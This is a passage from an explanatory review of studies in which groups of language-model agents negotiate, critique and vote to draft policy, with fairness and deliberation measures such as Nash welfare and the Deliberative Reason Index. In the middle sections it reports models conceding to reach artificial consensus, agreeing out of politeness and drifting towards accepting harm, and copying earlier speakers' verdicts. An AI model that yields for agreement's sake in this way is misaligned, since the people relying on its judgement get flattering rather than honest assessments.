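3. After every turn, GPT-4o-mini judges whether they have agreed on one concrete plan. They have at most seven turns.
4. If they agree, one copy writes up the solution, and GPT-4o-mini scores it from 0 to 5. A negotiation that ends without agreement scores zero.
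5. The system runs the same negotiation eight times, compares the scores, and makes the wording of the better dialogues more likely and that of the worse ones less likely.

The reward depends on the final answer, but the update changes only how the model talks during the negotiation. Anantaprayoon and colleagues thought the write-up was an easier task that needed less training.

Suppose seven of the eight negotiations score 4 and the last ends in deadlock, scoring 0. The average is 3.5, so each agreement is 0.5 above it and the deadlock is 3.5 below. The update then mostly discourages whatever led to the deadlock. This can teach the model to find better solutions, but also to concede early, which would produce artificial consensus. The researchers note that quicker agreement may be premature compromise.

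The objective, called Collective Agency, is the continual expansion of agency, meaning the capacity to act meaningfully, alone and together. It has four aspects: knowledge, benevolence (supporting other people's agency and well-being), power (the capacity to carry out an intention) and vitality (the ability to adapt, renew and grow). An answer scores 5 only if it advances all four together, and it scores 1 if it reduces agency, for instance by treating the conflict as zero-sum.

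That last criterion is awkward for policy. A night cap takes income from hosts to keep flats for tenants, and acknowledging this in a draft could earn a lower score than promising that everyone gains. A high score also means only that the answer fits this definition, and residents might have other priorities.

Anantaprayoon and colleagues compared three models: the original, one trained in pairs as described above, and one trained alone on the same objective. GPT-5.2 compared their answers two at a time, first for Collective Agency and then for how well they resolved the conflict. The table shows how often the first model in each row won. The first figure is for greedy decoding, where the model always writes the most probable next token, and the second is for sampling, where the choice of token is partly random.

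| | Collective Agency, conflict questions | Collective Agency, open-ended questions | Conflict resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained alone against original | 62.6% / 58.0% | 68.9% / 68.7% | 39.8% / 41.8% |
| Trained in pairs against original | 59.4% / 62.2% | 51.8% / 63.4% | 57.1% / 63.0% |
| Trained in pairs against trained alone | 49.1% / 51.4% | 38.4% / 40.4% | 67.7% / 72.8% |

Training a model alone brought it closer to the stated objective and made it worse at settling conflicts. The researchers found that its proposals often honoured the objective but were impractical. Training in pairs avoided this decline, and the resulting model beat the one trained alone in about 70% of conflict-resolution comparisons. The abstract's description of the two models as comparable on Collective Agency holds for conflict questions, but on open-ended questions the model trained in pairs won only about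 40% of the time.

The improvement is hard to attribute to the dialogue because the two training methods differed in other ways. The model trained alone was given planning tasks, such as organising a family holiday, and scored its own answers, while the model trained in pairs was given dilemmas much like the conflict questions in the test. A model trained alone on the same 1,100 dilemmas, with the same judge, might have done as well. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of negotiating from the effect of seeing value conflicts.

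The judges are another weak point. When GPT-5.2 rescored 100 dialogues that GPT-4o-mini had scored, the two gave the same score to only 28, and the correlation was 0.24. Anantaprayoon and colleagues reply that training uses only the order of the scores, and that GPT-5.2's average did rise with each step of GPT-4o-mini's scale. But GPT-5.2's average was 3.22 for answers that GPT-4o-mini had scored 3 and only 3.58 for those it had scored 5. With averages that close, the two judges must often rank a pair of answers differently, and training depends on those rankings.

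One of the printed examples shows that a model judge can overlook serious flaws in an answer. A therapist's client confesses to a crime for which somebody else is in prison. The answer from the model trained in pairs is to guide the client towards a voluntary confession, with the claim that this "ensures the innocent person is exonerated". It doesn't cover what the therapist should do if the client refuses, which is the main difficulty in the case. GPT-5.2, the judge, preferred this answer to the original model's, partly because the original promised too much by "ensuring" exoneration, even though the preferred answer makes the same promise.

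For a city's purposes, the study compares two ways of training a model, not group deliberation against a single prompt. All three models apparently negotiated before answering the conflict questions, since the paper reports the number of negotiation rounds for each. No human rated the results.

### Texts that a chosen audience prefers

*Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project from the University of Michigan, used human raters. It introduced a software library for simulating groups. Users define the agents, choose which agents can read which others' replies, and can add a moderator to summarize. The library can also base a persona on a real respondent to the American National Election Studies, a survey of US citizens, by putting that person's demographics and political views into the prompt.

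In three experiments, the researchers had a simulated group and a single model write short texts for a political audience. They recruited 20 members of that audience per experiment and showed them the texts in pairs, without revealing which method produced each text.

| Text and audience | Simulated group | Single model | Chose the group's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panel offer, for conservatives | Ten personas say what they want, and a moderator writes the offer | One plain prompt | 88% (84–91%) |
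| Charter school, for liberal parents | Three personas criticise a draft, and another agent revises it | One prompt with step-by-step reasoning | 69% (63–74%) |
| Homeless shelter, for liberals | Three personas criticise a draft, and another agent revises it | One prompt with step-by-step reasoning | 66% (60–73%) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and 50% would mean no preference. These are direct comparisons, and the shelter experiment comes close to testing what a city would want to know. Its agents had political profiles and a task close to public policy, and a single model did the same task. People who might live near the shelter judged the result. However, the experiment lacks an equal token budget and a full policy text.

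The solar panel result is the largest, but it isn't evidence for deliberation, because the ten personas answered separately and never saw one another's replies. Ashkinaze and colleagues think the personas helped by replacing political clichés with practical concerns. In early trials, a model that had to appeal to conservatives produced clichés, such as a company founded by a veteran. The simulated conservatives mostly asked for practical features, and the researchers expected them to raise things like rural weather. If the researchers are right, a single prompt that warned against political clichés and asked for practical concerns might have closed much of the gap.

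The other two experiments used the same procedure as the rental group, with critics and a reviser, but for only one round. That takes five calls (a draft, three critiques and a revision), compared with one for the single model. The researchers didn't test whether readers would have liked the best of five independent drafts just as much, or a draft the model had criticised and revised by itself. They call their baselines reasonable for a developer with no examples to work from, and suggest stronger ones for future work, including messages written by experts.

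Even a well-controlled comparison would only show which text the audience preferred. In the shelter experiment, simulated liberals said what would make the proposal more compelling to them, and human raters chose the proposal they found more compelling. The experiment did not ask homeless people for their views. A curfew or a strict limit on beds can win over the neighbours but make the shelter less useful to the people who need it. Ashkinaze and colleagues recognise that a system that finds what an audience likes can also manipulate it. Opponents of charter schools, for instance, would not welcome a tool that makes the schools attractive to liberals.

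The models were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, which their developers have since replaced. The later prototypes KITA AI and OmouAI have no comparable human ratings.

### Groups that accept more harm

A group can also change the values in a text when nobody has assigned it a value or an audience. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) found such a change in dilemmas where harming one person would save several others. Utilitarian judgments are based on the total good an act does, and deontological judgments on whether it breaks a moral duty. Human groups tend to be more utilitarian than individuals, and the researchers tested whether the same is true of language models.

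The study tested Llama 3.3, QwQ, Qwen3, Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1. In the solo condition, a model read a dilemma, wrote a private argument and rated the act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma over six rounds to try to reach a consensus, and then each gave a private argument and rating. The design directly compares a model alone with a homogeneous group, but the output is a rating rather than a policy.

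Groups gave higher ratings than solo models, and the increase came from "personal" dilemmas, in which someone harms a victim directly, for example by pushing one person to save five. The effect in these dilemmas was about 0.6 on the log-odds scale, which multiplies the odds of a rating above any given point by about 1.8. If a solo model rated an act above 4 in 20% of cases, a group would do so in about 31%. All six models shifted. Gemma 3 had the largest effect, at 1.65, which would raise the same 20% to 57%. GPT-4.1 had the smallest, at 0.57, and its shift was statistically significant only in groups of more than two.

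Groups and solo models did not differ significantly in "impersonal" dilemmas, where someone causes harm indirectly, such as by flipping a switch. This matters for drafting because any harm a by-law does is usually indirect, through a general rule. But groups were also more accepting of harm in a set of dilemmas drawn from historical events, some of which involved harm short of death, so the shift may extend beyond cases like pushing someone off a bridge.

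It is still unclear why the groups shifted. Keshmirian and colleagues cite research that attributes the utilitarian shift in human groups to greater attention to consequences. For language models, they suggest causes that vary by model, including weaker attachment to moral rules and greater impartiality (equal concern for strangers and for people one knows). These explanations are inconsistent. The July 2025 version describes GPT-4.1 as a rule-follower that makes exceptions when the benefit is large, whereas the researchers' conference poster calls it an impartial utilitarian. The July version also reports that impartiality rose across the models taken together, but five of the six estimates in the accompanying table are negative.

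A discussion printed in the appendix suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the agents seem to be polite more than they are reasoning morally. They discuss a case in which an enemy doctor will experiment on both of a parent's children unless the parent hands one over. Their successive ratings of how acceptable it would be to choose a child are 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5. Each agent praises the other's last message and finds the circumstances a little more excusing, and the rating rises by one point each time until it reaches 5. The agents add very little new after the second message. This is only one transcript, so it can't explain the average. The researchers also searched the arguments for features that make people more utilitarian, such as emotional or abstract language, but these didn't explain the shift.

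Longer reflection might also produce it, even without a partner. The poster describes a control in which a single model repeatedly criticises and revises its own reasoning, but reports no results for it.

People can go along with a group without being convinced. Marginal Revolution's *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2021) reproduces the highlights of an earlier experiment by Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami, in which people agreed to a more utilitarian group verdict but their individual judgments stayed the same. A language model's private rating is a weaker check for this kind of conformity, because the prompt for it contains the whole discussion.

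Whether the shift improves or worsens alignment depends on what the group is for. Keshmirian and colleagues consider impartiality easier to defend than a general readiness to break rules, since legal systems also require it. But impartiality can be a fault when a council answers to its residents, because an impartial rental group would care as much about visitors as about tenants. And if the agents accept the ruin of a few hosts for a larger total benefit, the result may do badly on egalitarian welfare. The study can't show whether alignment improved, because it measures the group's distance from the solo model and not from any public. If residents are more utilitarian than the solo model, the discussion may have brought the agents closer to them. Human raters read about 1% of the arguments, but they judged how utilitarian each argument was, not whether they agreed with it.

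The composition of the group can reverse the shift. The version presented at NeurIPS in late 2025 added experiments with different prompts and mixtures of agents. Pairs of two different models became less utilitarian than solo models (−0.30), while pairs of the same model became more so (+0.29). Pairing models of different sizes produced a much larger utilitarian shift (+1.40), so mixing models doesn't reliably prevent it.

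The researchers also told some agents to reason deontologically and others to reason as utilitarians. When two deontological agents talked, their ratings became more utilitarian (+0.377), even though they shared a value profile. When one agent of each kind talked, the ratings became less utilitarian (−0.323). A designer who wants critics to keep a particular moral position may therefore do better to have them talk with an agent that disagrees than with one that agrees, at least in pairs.

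### The effect of who answers first

In October 2025, Sachdeva and van Nuenen studied everyday dilemmas rather than extreme ones. They took 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum that Wan and colleagues later used, choosing those on which commenters disagreed most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged who was at fault, with verdicts such as "the author", "the other side", "everyone" or "nobody". No model had a value profile, so any differences between them came from the models themselves.

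In the parallel format, two models answer at the same time. If they disagree, each reads the other's reply and answers again, for up to four rounds. The opening verdicts show what each model thinks unaided. GPT cleared the author in 79% to 85% of cases, Claude in about 55% and Gemini in about 51%. The models then differed enormously in how often they revised their opening verdict:

| Pair | Revision rates | Never agreed |
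|---|---|---|
| GPT and Claude | GPT 3.1%, Claude 28.2% | 9.4% |
| GPT and Gemini | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% | 17.4% |
| Claude and Gemini | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% | 11.5% |

When one model rarely changes its verdict, the models usually agree on that model's opening verdict. GPT appealed more often to personal autonomy and boundaries, while Claude and Gemini appealed more often to empathy and constructive dialogue. After changing their verdicts, Claude and Gemini often adopted GPT's liberty values. Sachdeva and van Nuenen treat the values a model adopts as a sign of which values are persuasive. However, a model that has changed its verdict has to justify the new one, and the easiest reasons to use are those other models have already given.

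In the sequential format, the second model sees the first one's verdict before giving its own, and GPT's resistance to the other model's verdict disappeared. With Claude first and GPT second, the two agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time. With GPT first, they agreed in that round only about 40% of the time, compared with 66% when neither could see the other's verdict. Gemini also followed whichever model preceded it.

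To measure this, the researchers fitted a statistical model with separate terms for repeating one's own last verdict and for copying a verdict given earlier in the same round. For GPT, a previous speaker's verdict multiplied the odds of choosing that verdict by 8.68. If GPT would otherwise have chosen "nobody" 20% of the time, one earlier speaker giving that verdict would raise the figure to 68%. The factor was 5.21 for Gemini and 1.05, almost no effect, for Claude. GPT also had the strongest tendency to repeat its own last verdict, with a factor of 8.27, so it apparently sticks to its first verdict, which depends heavily on what it has just read.

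When three models answered in turn, they reached agreement in nearly every case, but the order in which they answered could change the verdict. The group found the author not at fault in over 70% of cases when GPT answered first and Claude last, but this effect disappeared when Claude answered second.

The original prompt told the models to prioritize reaching the correct verdict. When a new prompt gave more weight to consensus, GPT revised its verdicts five times as often against Claude and eighteen times as often against Gemini. But agreement between GPT and Claude rose only from 90.6% to 93.8%, partly because the models sometimes swapped positions.

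The study compares discussion formats but does not measure which verdicts were better. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment once, with models they described as already outdated, so the figures for particular models are unlikely to carry over to current ones. The order effect is easier to guard against than to predict. A city could have the critics answer in parallel, or run the same group several times with a different agent speaking first and check whether the 90-night cap remains.

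## Fairness: how the result treats each party

A group could settle on the same cap on nights whichever agent speaks first and still leave one party much worse off than the others. Whether that is fair depends on both the process and the result. A fair process hears every party and weighs its arguments by the same standard, while a fair result distributes the gains and losses acceptably. Neither guarantees the other, since the tenants' agent may object in both rounds without any of its objections reaching the by-law, and a single model may write a rule that serves tenants well without consulting anyone.

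### Total, egalitarian and Nash welfare

To compare results, researchers need a score for how well a draft serves each party and a rule for combining the scores. Besides egalitarian welfare, which is the lowest score, they can use total welfare, which adds the scores up, or Nash welfare, named after the mathematician John Nash, which multiplies them. Suppose three parties score two drafts from 0 to 1:

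| | Hosts | Neighbours | Tenants | Total | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.081 |
| Draft B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.18 |

Draft A does better on the total, and draft B does better on the other two measures. Draft A would also win a majority vote, because hosts and neighbours both prefer it.

Egalitarian welfare depends only on the worst-off party's score. It would rank a draft that scores 0.5 with all three parties above one that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.49, although the second is far better for two parties and barely worse for the third. The product of the scores ranks the second draft higher (0.397 against 0.125), but it still gives more weight to gains for parties with low scores, because it depends on proportional changes. Raising the tenants' score from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the product, while raising the hosts' score from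 0.8 to 0.9 increases it by an eighth. A city would have to choose among these measures before it could tell whether a group had written a fairer rule than a single model.

### When the speaker's label changes the hearing

A group can give every agent a turn and still treat some agents as more credible than others. To test for this, Li, Liu and Feng (2025), in *From Single to Societal*, generated the opening answers in advance and then gave agents a gender or race persona that the other agents could see, so the apparent speaker changed but the opening words stayed the same. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3. In one task, agents with conflicting answers to 455 graduate-level science questions tried to agree. In the other, agents tried to change another agent's mind about 854 claims on subjects such as politics and ethics.

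The researchers measured a persona's trustworthiness by how often an agent without a persona adopted its position, and its insistence by how often it kept its position against such an agent. The gap between the most and least trusted personas averaged 6.7 percentage points, and the gap in insistence averaged 4.7. On the persuasion task, GPT-4o agents adopted the position of a White persona in 66.4% of cases and those of Black, Hispanic and Asian personas in 76.3% to 78.7%.

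Most of this gap seems to come from extra deference to the three personas other than the White one, although Li and colleagues describe it as distrust of advantaged groups. When neither agent had a persona, GPT-4o gave way in 67.9% of cases, almost as often as it did to the White persona. The pattern for gender is also less uniform than the paper suggests, since the male persona was the most trusted of the five with DeepSeek-V3 on the science questions.

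Agents were also more easily persuaded by members of their own group. On the persuasion task, Gemini agents changed their minds in 46.0% of cases when both agents had the same race persona, compared with 33.7% across all pairs. This in-group favouritism was weaker on the science questions, where it was slightly reversed for Gemini agents with race personas. *Truth or Tribe* (2026) raises the concern that persona agents may discount valuable information because it comes from outside their group.

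More discussion didn't correct the bias. In five-round exchanges on Gemini, Black personas persuaded White ones more often than the reverse, and the difference grew from 10 to 27 points as the researchers added persuaders. With GPT-4o, the labels also affected the groups' final accuracy on the science questions, which was 10% higher when Black personas started with the correct answer and White personas with the wrong one than in the reverse case.

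The study compares groups with other groups, but it shows that the bias arises in the exchange between personas. When the personas answered the science questions alone on Gemini, accuracy differed by only 2.2 points between genders, compared with a gap of 10.8 points for trustworthiness. A single model drafting alone would avoid this bias, though it may have others.

The figures may not carry over to the rental group, because "tenant" is not a race or a gender. However, Zhou and colleagues and Ashkinaze and colleagues both gave some of their agents demographic details. A designer could hide the labels and give the drafting agent four unsigned critiques. That should reduce differences in how much the agents are trusted, but not in how strongly they insist, since each would still know its own persona. Li and colleagues didn't test hiding the labels.

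### Dividing a hospital's resources

*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, April 2026) examined who gains when two agents divide a hospital's resources among eight patients. The patients differed in medical need, chance of survival, age, race, income and citizenship. The standard hospital had three intensive-care beds, two ventilators, three surgical slots, 80 hours of nursing and limited stocks of two drugs. The agents ran on Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, open models with about 70 billion parameters.

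The first agent received an ethical framework through retrieval. In each round, a search program added the five most relevant passages from a philosophical text to the agent's prompt. The utilitarian agent's passages came from John Stuart Mill, for example, and the Rawlsian agent's from John Rawls, who held that a just arrangement does the best it can for the worst-off. The second agent either had no framework or was told to favour patients who were White, young, male, wealthy and citizens. Over three rounds, each agent proposed a complete allocation, defended it and read the other's. There were 600 debates, covering every combination of 50 sets of patients, six frameworks and the two versions of the second agent.

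The fairness scores are based on the share of each patient's needs that an allocation meets. A patient who needs an intensive-care bed, a ventilator and nursing but gets only nursing scores 1/3. The utilitarian score is the sum of these shares, each multiplied by the patient's chance of survival. The Rawlsian score, a measure of egalitarian welfare, is the lowest share. Other scores measure inequality or give extra weight to poor or vulnerable patients. The table shows the average Rawlsian score of each agent's final proposal.

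| Framework of the first agent | First agent, neutral partner | Neutral partner | First agent, biased partner | Biased partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (greatest total benefit) | 0.504 | 0.418 | 0.462 | 0.233 |
| Egalitarian (least inequality) | 0.673 | 0.573 | 0.615 | 0.283 |
| Rawlsian (worst-off first) | 0.668 | 0.371 | 0.593 | 0.061 |
| Prioritarian (extra weight for the worse-off) | 0.743 | 0.658 | 0.711 | 0.503 |
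| Care ethics (dependency and relationships) | 0.703 | 0.525 | 0.615 | 0.185 |

Chaki and colleagues also ran a libertarian framework, but their results table omits it.

The agent with a framework always proposed a better allocation for the worst-off patient than its partner did, but the biased partner stayed biased. In one debate, the biased agent first gave four patients nothing. By the third round, it offered one of them five units of a drug and five hours of nursing but still refused that patient surgery. The researchers conclude that an egalitarian agent can reduce a biased agent's bias but can't be expected to eliminate it.

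Their main, stronger claim is that the joint final allocation can meet fairness standards that neither agent would have reached alone. However, they report scores only for each agent's own final proposal, not for a joint allocation, and the study has no arm in which one agent allocates the resources by itself. The table also shows that, under every framework, the first agent's proposals were worse for the worst-off patient when its partner was biased, so the discussion may have worsened a good plan as well as improved a bad one.

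Fairness fell in the one debate with scores from before and after the discussion. A utilitarian agent's opening plan met at least half of every patient's needs, but after three rounds the lowest share for any patient had fallen to a quarter. Both final plans also allocated more of one drug than the hospital had, 50 and 53 units against a stock of 45. Chaki and colleagues present this debate as a negative example. They also excluded impossible plans before running their statistical tests, so the test results don't reflect failures of this kind.

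The frameworks influenced the agents surprisingly little. The Rawlsian agent came fourth of the five on the Rawlsian score, and the utilitarian agent came third on the utilitarian score (5.17, against 5.54 for the prioritarian). Chaki and colleagues suspect that the models lean towards prioritarian views, in line with earlier findings that language models lean left.

The design suggests simpler explanations. In the utilitarian debate described above, the program searched Mill for terms including "maximin" and "worst-off protection", which are Rawls's ideas. The scoring also counts a need as met if the patient gets any amount, so one hour of nursing scores the same as twelve. An agent that gives every patient a little of everything will do well on almost every score, whatever its philosophy.

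Zohny's ADEPT (2025) uses a panel of simulated ethicists instead of a pair of negotiators. A panel can include more theories, but whoever selects the ethicists still decides which theories are represented, just as KITA AI's roster determines which stakeholders are represented.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Chaki and colleagues argue that no debate procedure can guarantee a fair result, and they base this on a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow studied rules that combine people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. He asked that such a rule should

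- produce a consistent ranking whatever the individual rankings are
- put X above Y if everyone does
- order X and Y only by how people rank those two
- never let one person's ranking always prevail.

He proved that no rule can do all four.

Majority voting can fail to produce a consistent collective ranking. Suppose tenants, neighbours and hosts have one vote each. Tenants rank a night cap first, then a permit auction, then a tourist tax. Neighbours rank the auction first, then the tax, then the cap. Hosts rank the tax first, then the cap, then the auction. The cap then beats the auction, the auction beats the tax, and the tax beats the cap, each by two votes to one.

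Rankings leave out how strongly each party feels, and adding that information can break the deadlock:

| | Tenants | Neighbours | Hosts | Total | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night cap | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.270 |
| Permit auction | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.096 |
| Tourist tax | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.049 |

These scores preserve everyone's ranking, and the cap wins on all three measures. Arrow's theorem doesn't cover these measures because they use more than rankings. But the total and the minimum require assuming that 0.6 means as much for hosts as for tenants, which people can reasonably dispute. The triage scores already depend on the same kind of assumption because they compare the shares of different patients' needs.

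The theorem also concerns rules that must work for every possible set of rankings, so a particular dispute may still have a fair solution. The biased agent's prompt, not the theorem, adequately explains why the agent kept refusing surgery.

The triage study relies only on the simpler point that measures of fairness can disagree. Chaki and colleagues prove this with an example in which a cake is divided between Alex and Eli. Alex enjoys each extra slice more than the one before, so the total score is highest when Alex gets the whole cake. Eli doesn't like cake but wants to be included, and scores zero without a slice, so the lowest score is zero unless Eli gets one. No division maximizes both the total and the lowest score. Drafts A and B conflict in the same way, and a city can't resolve the conflict by having agents discuss it for longer, because someone has to decide how much the worst-off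 party should count.

### Equal accuracy across cultures

Fairness can also mean that a system works equally well for everyone. Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, using 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. For each story, a model had to decide whether the behaviour followed the local norm, broke it, or did neither. The researchers sorted the countries into eight cultural groups and divided each group's accuracy by that of the English-speaking group to get a parity score. If a method is right 80% of the time on English-speaking countries and 76% on Latin American ones, Latin America's score is 0.95.

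Ki and colleagues tested all 21 pairs of seven models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. In a debate, each model answered, commented on the other's answer and then answered again. If they still disagreed, a model with 27 billion parameters decided. No agent had a value profile. Unlike the triage study, this study compared debate directly with single models, using one arm in which a model answered alone and another in which it reflected on its own answer and revised it. The accuracy figures are averages over the models or pairs.

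| | Accuracy | Average parity |
|---|---|---|
| Single model, norm not stated | 48.6% | 0.905 |
| Single model, norm stated in the prompt | 66.9% | 0.960 |
| Single model, revising its own answer | 68.9% | 0.969 |
| Debate | 76.3% | 0.972 |
| Debate in which agents may reflect instead | 75.6% | 0.958 |
| The larger model alone | 79.2% | 0.964 |

Debate raised accuracy by about nine points over a single small model, although part of the gain came from the larger model that settled disagreements. The larger model did better by itself than the average debate.

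The gain in parity was much smaller. Debate raised the average from 0.960 to 0.972, and a single model that revised its own answer achieved most of that gain. Stating the relevant norm in the prompt had raised parity by 0.055, more than four times as much as debate did. For a city, this suggests putting the vacancy survey and the tenants' complaints into the prompt before adding a tenants' agent. The best pair reached a parity of 0.994, but this was the highest result among 42 combinations of pair and format, so luck probably contributed.

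The etiquette test also lacks the conflict between parties that makes policy hard. A correct answer about Egypt doesn't make the answers about Ireland worse, so a method can improve for every country at once. Hosts and tenants can't both get the cap on rental nights they want, and equal accuracy doesn't determine where to set it.

### Fair statements without a conversation

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2026) presents a method in which the parties never speak to one another, so it should produce less fair drafts if critique improves fairness. A language model writes one token at a time, giving each possible next token a probability. The method prompts the model with one participant's opinion and treats these probabilities as a measure of how well each token suits that person. Repeating this for every participant gives each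 possible next token one score per person.

In their example, one participant wants solar power and another wants nuclear. After the words "We should", both give "invest in clean energy" a probability of 0.7. The next phrase, "with a diverse portfolio", gets 0.8 from the first participant and 0.9 from the second, so the whole statement scores 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Ending with "prioritizing solar" instead would score 0.49 and 0.14, and "We should go nuclear" scores 0.2 and 0.6. The first statement has the highest minimum score, so it has the best egalitarian welfare.

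There are too many possible statements to check them all, so beam search extends only the few partial statements that score highest for the worst-off party. Another method, finite lookahead, examines the next few tokens before choosing one. Without lookahead, the search might choose vague words over a controversial phrase that a later qualification would have made acceptable.

Blair and Larson also show how to choose a statement by a lottery that maximises Nash welfare, the product of participants' expected scores. Suppose two participants accept only statement X and a third accepts only Y. If X wins with probability p, their expected scores are p, p and 1 − p, and the product p²(1 − p) is highest when p is 2/3. Y therefore has a one-in-three chance, whereas maximising the total score would always choose X. They prove that under such a lottery, no subgroup could take a share of the probability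 proportional to its size and use it to make one of its members better off without making another member worse off. This guarantee is attractive for minorities, but few councils would choose a by-law by lottery.

The main experiment used written opinions from four or five people on each of three issues, such as whether Britain should have closer ties to Europe. It measured the statement's perplexity for the worst-off participant, which is lower when a model prompted with that person's opinion assigns the statement a higher probability. A perplexity of 2.87 corresponds to a typical probability of about 35% per token, and 15.69 to about 6%.

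| Method | Worst-off perplexity |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 |
| Finite lookahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four drafts | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine, prompted version | 9.67 |
| Habermas Machine, original statement | 15.69 |

The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2024, drafts several statements from people's opinions, picks one by vote and revises it after critiques. In the prompted version, a model writes the critiques on the participants' behalf, much as the critics do in the rental group.

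The comparison gives the search methods an advantage because beam search, lookahead and best-of-four selection all choose text by the participants' probabilities, which also determine the grade. The Habermas Machine doesn't choose text this way. Blair and Larson acknowledge that the original machine's statements may also have scored badly because a different model wrote them.

A longer version that Blair and Larson released in October 2025 includes a single draft with no selection. On five issues, with Gemma 2 writing and grading, perplexity for the worst-off participant was 18.6 for the single draft and 15.5 to 19.6 for the Habermas procedure, depending on the number of candidates. With Llama grading, it was 11.9 for the single draft and 11.7 to 13.7 for the procedure. By this measure, critique and revision helped the worst-off participant no more than a single prompt did. Picking the best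 of five drafts lowered perplexity to 9.8 with Gemma grading and 7.7 with Llama grading.

Beam search lost most of its lead in these further tests. GPT-4.1 ranked six methods' statements from each participant's point of view, and the researchers recorded each method's worst rank. The worst rank averaged 3.3 for the best of 50 drafts, 4.3 for the best of ten, 5.1 for beam search and 5.4 for the Habermas procedure. Generating more drafts and choosing carefully among them worked better than token-level search or critiques.

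The statements themselves raise doubts about the perplexity measure. Two of five people said we live in a golden age of democracy, but the statement with the best score, from beam search, begins by flatly denying it. In a test with 41 opinions on how to improve a county in Kentucky, beam search again had the best perplexity, at 3.29, with a fairly general list of needs such as affordable housing and better roads. The prompted Habermas Machine had the worst, at 14.08, but only its statement mentioned tenants' rights. Low perplexity may partly reflect familiar wording, which is easy to predict whatever a person believes.

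Blair and Larson checked the probabilities against 42 people's ratings of statements about abortion. The correlation was positive and rose as the model received more of each person's opinion, but the researchers call it somewhat low even when the model had the full text. Nobody asked the participants in the consensus experiments whether the statements were fair to them.

Other evidence suggests that conversation may have an advantage. *Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Uchoa and colleagues in which mediation by a language model could favour marginalised groups, while combining preferences by a formal rule tended to raise overall benefit. Drafts A and B show how a formal rule can leave one group badly off, since a majority vote picks A and leaves tenants with 0.1. But a rule that picks the draft whose worst-off party does best would protect the tenants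 without any conversation, and Uchoa and colleagues tested only one formal rule.

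## Reasoning about questions with no correct answer

A draft can protect the worst-off party and still rest on bad reasoning, and there is no correct cap on rental nights to check that reasoning against. Researchers could compare drafts with the by-law the council eventually passed, or with the majority view in a poll, but that would measure how well the agents predict councillors' or residents' choices, as the Flemish coalition simulation did. A model judge can score policy analysis without a reference answer, as in Prakash's work, but the score depends on the standard of good policy that the model applies.

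Political scientists had the same problem evaluating citizens' assemblies, in which a cross-section of the public studies an issue, discusses it and makes recommendations. They developed measures that don't depend on what the assembly concludes, and researchers have begun to apply these measures to language models.

### Discourse quality, meta-consensus and diversity

Discourse quality describes how participants talk. Human coders score each contribution for whether it gives reasons, respects other people and appeals to the common good. A program called AQuA automates this scoring.

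Meta-consensus is a shared understanding of how considerations lead to preferences. Suppose tenants and hosts both accept that a cap on short-term rental nights is worthwhile only if it returns flats to long-term tenants. Tenants expect that it will and hosts doubt it, so they disagree about the cap, but each side can explain why the other takes its position. Niemeyer, in *Intersubjective Reasoning and the Formation of Metaconsensus*, treats this understanding as what genuine deliberation ought to produce.

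Diversity is how far apart the participants' views are. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) measures it as the average distance between their survey answers. This measure covers their reasons as well as their preferred policies, whereas Sela's first-choice concentration covers only their top choice.

A group can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Four copies of a model might exchange courteous, well-argued messages in favour of the 90-night cap even though they had nothing to disagree about. Flechtner therefore argues that a system has to pass on all three before anyone can claim it deliberates, and that even passing wouldn't prove that it does.

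### The Deliberative Reason Index

The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) measures meta-consensus with a survey. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) includes the case of a citizens' jury on a road through the Daintree rainforest in Australia. Jurors sorted statements, such as that the road was damaging the coral reefs below, by how much they agreed with them. They also ranked five options, from laying bitumen to closing the road.

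For each pair of participants, the researchers calculate one correlation between their answers to the statements (c) and another between their rankings of the options (p). A correlation of 1 means that two people put everything in the same order, and −1 means that they put it in opposite orders. If two people's reasons are very similar, their preferences should be too, so the index penalises any gap between c and p. In the version that Flechtner prints, with n as the number of pairs,

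DRI = 1 − (2/n) × the sum of |c − p| over all pairs

Here is how it works for three agents on the rental rule:

| Pair | Reasons (c) | Preferences (p) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants and hosts | −0.7 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| Tenants and neighbours | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Hosts and neighbours | −0.7 | −0.9 | 0.2 |

The average gap is 0.2, so the index is 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. Hosts disagree sharply with both others, but the score is fairly high because they disagree about the reasons to nearly the same degree.

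Flechtner gives the range as −1 to 1, but the formula allows lower scores. A gap can be as large as 2, so two agents with identical reasons and opposite rankings would score 1 − 2 × 2 = −3. If five agents had identical reasons but three ranked the options one way and two the opposite way, the group would score −1.4.

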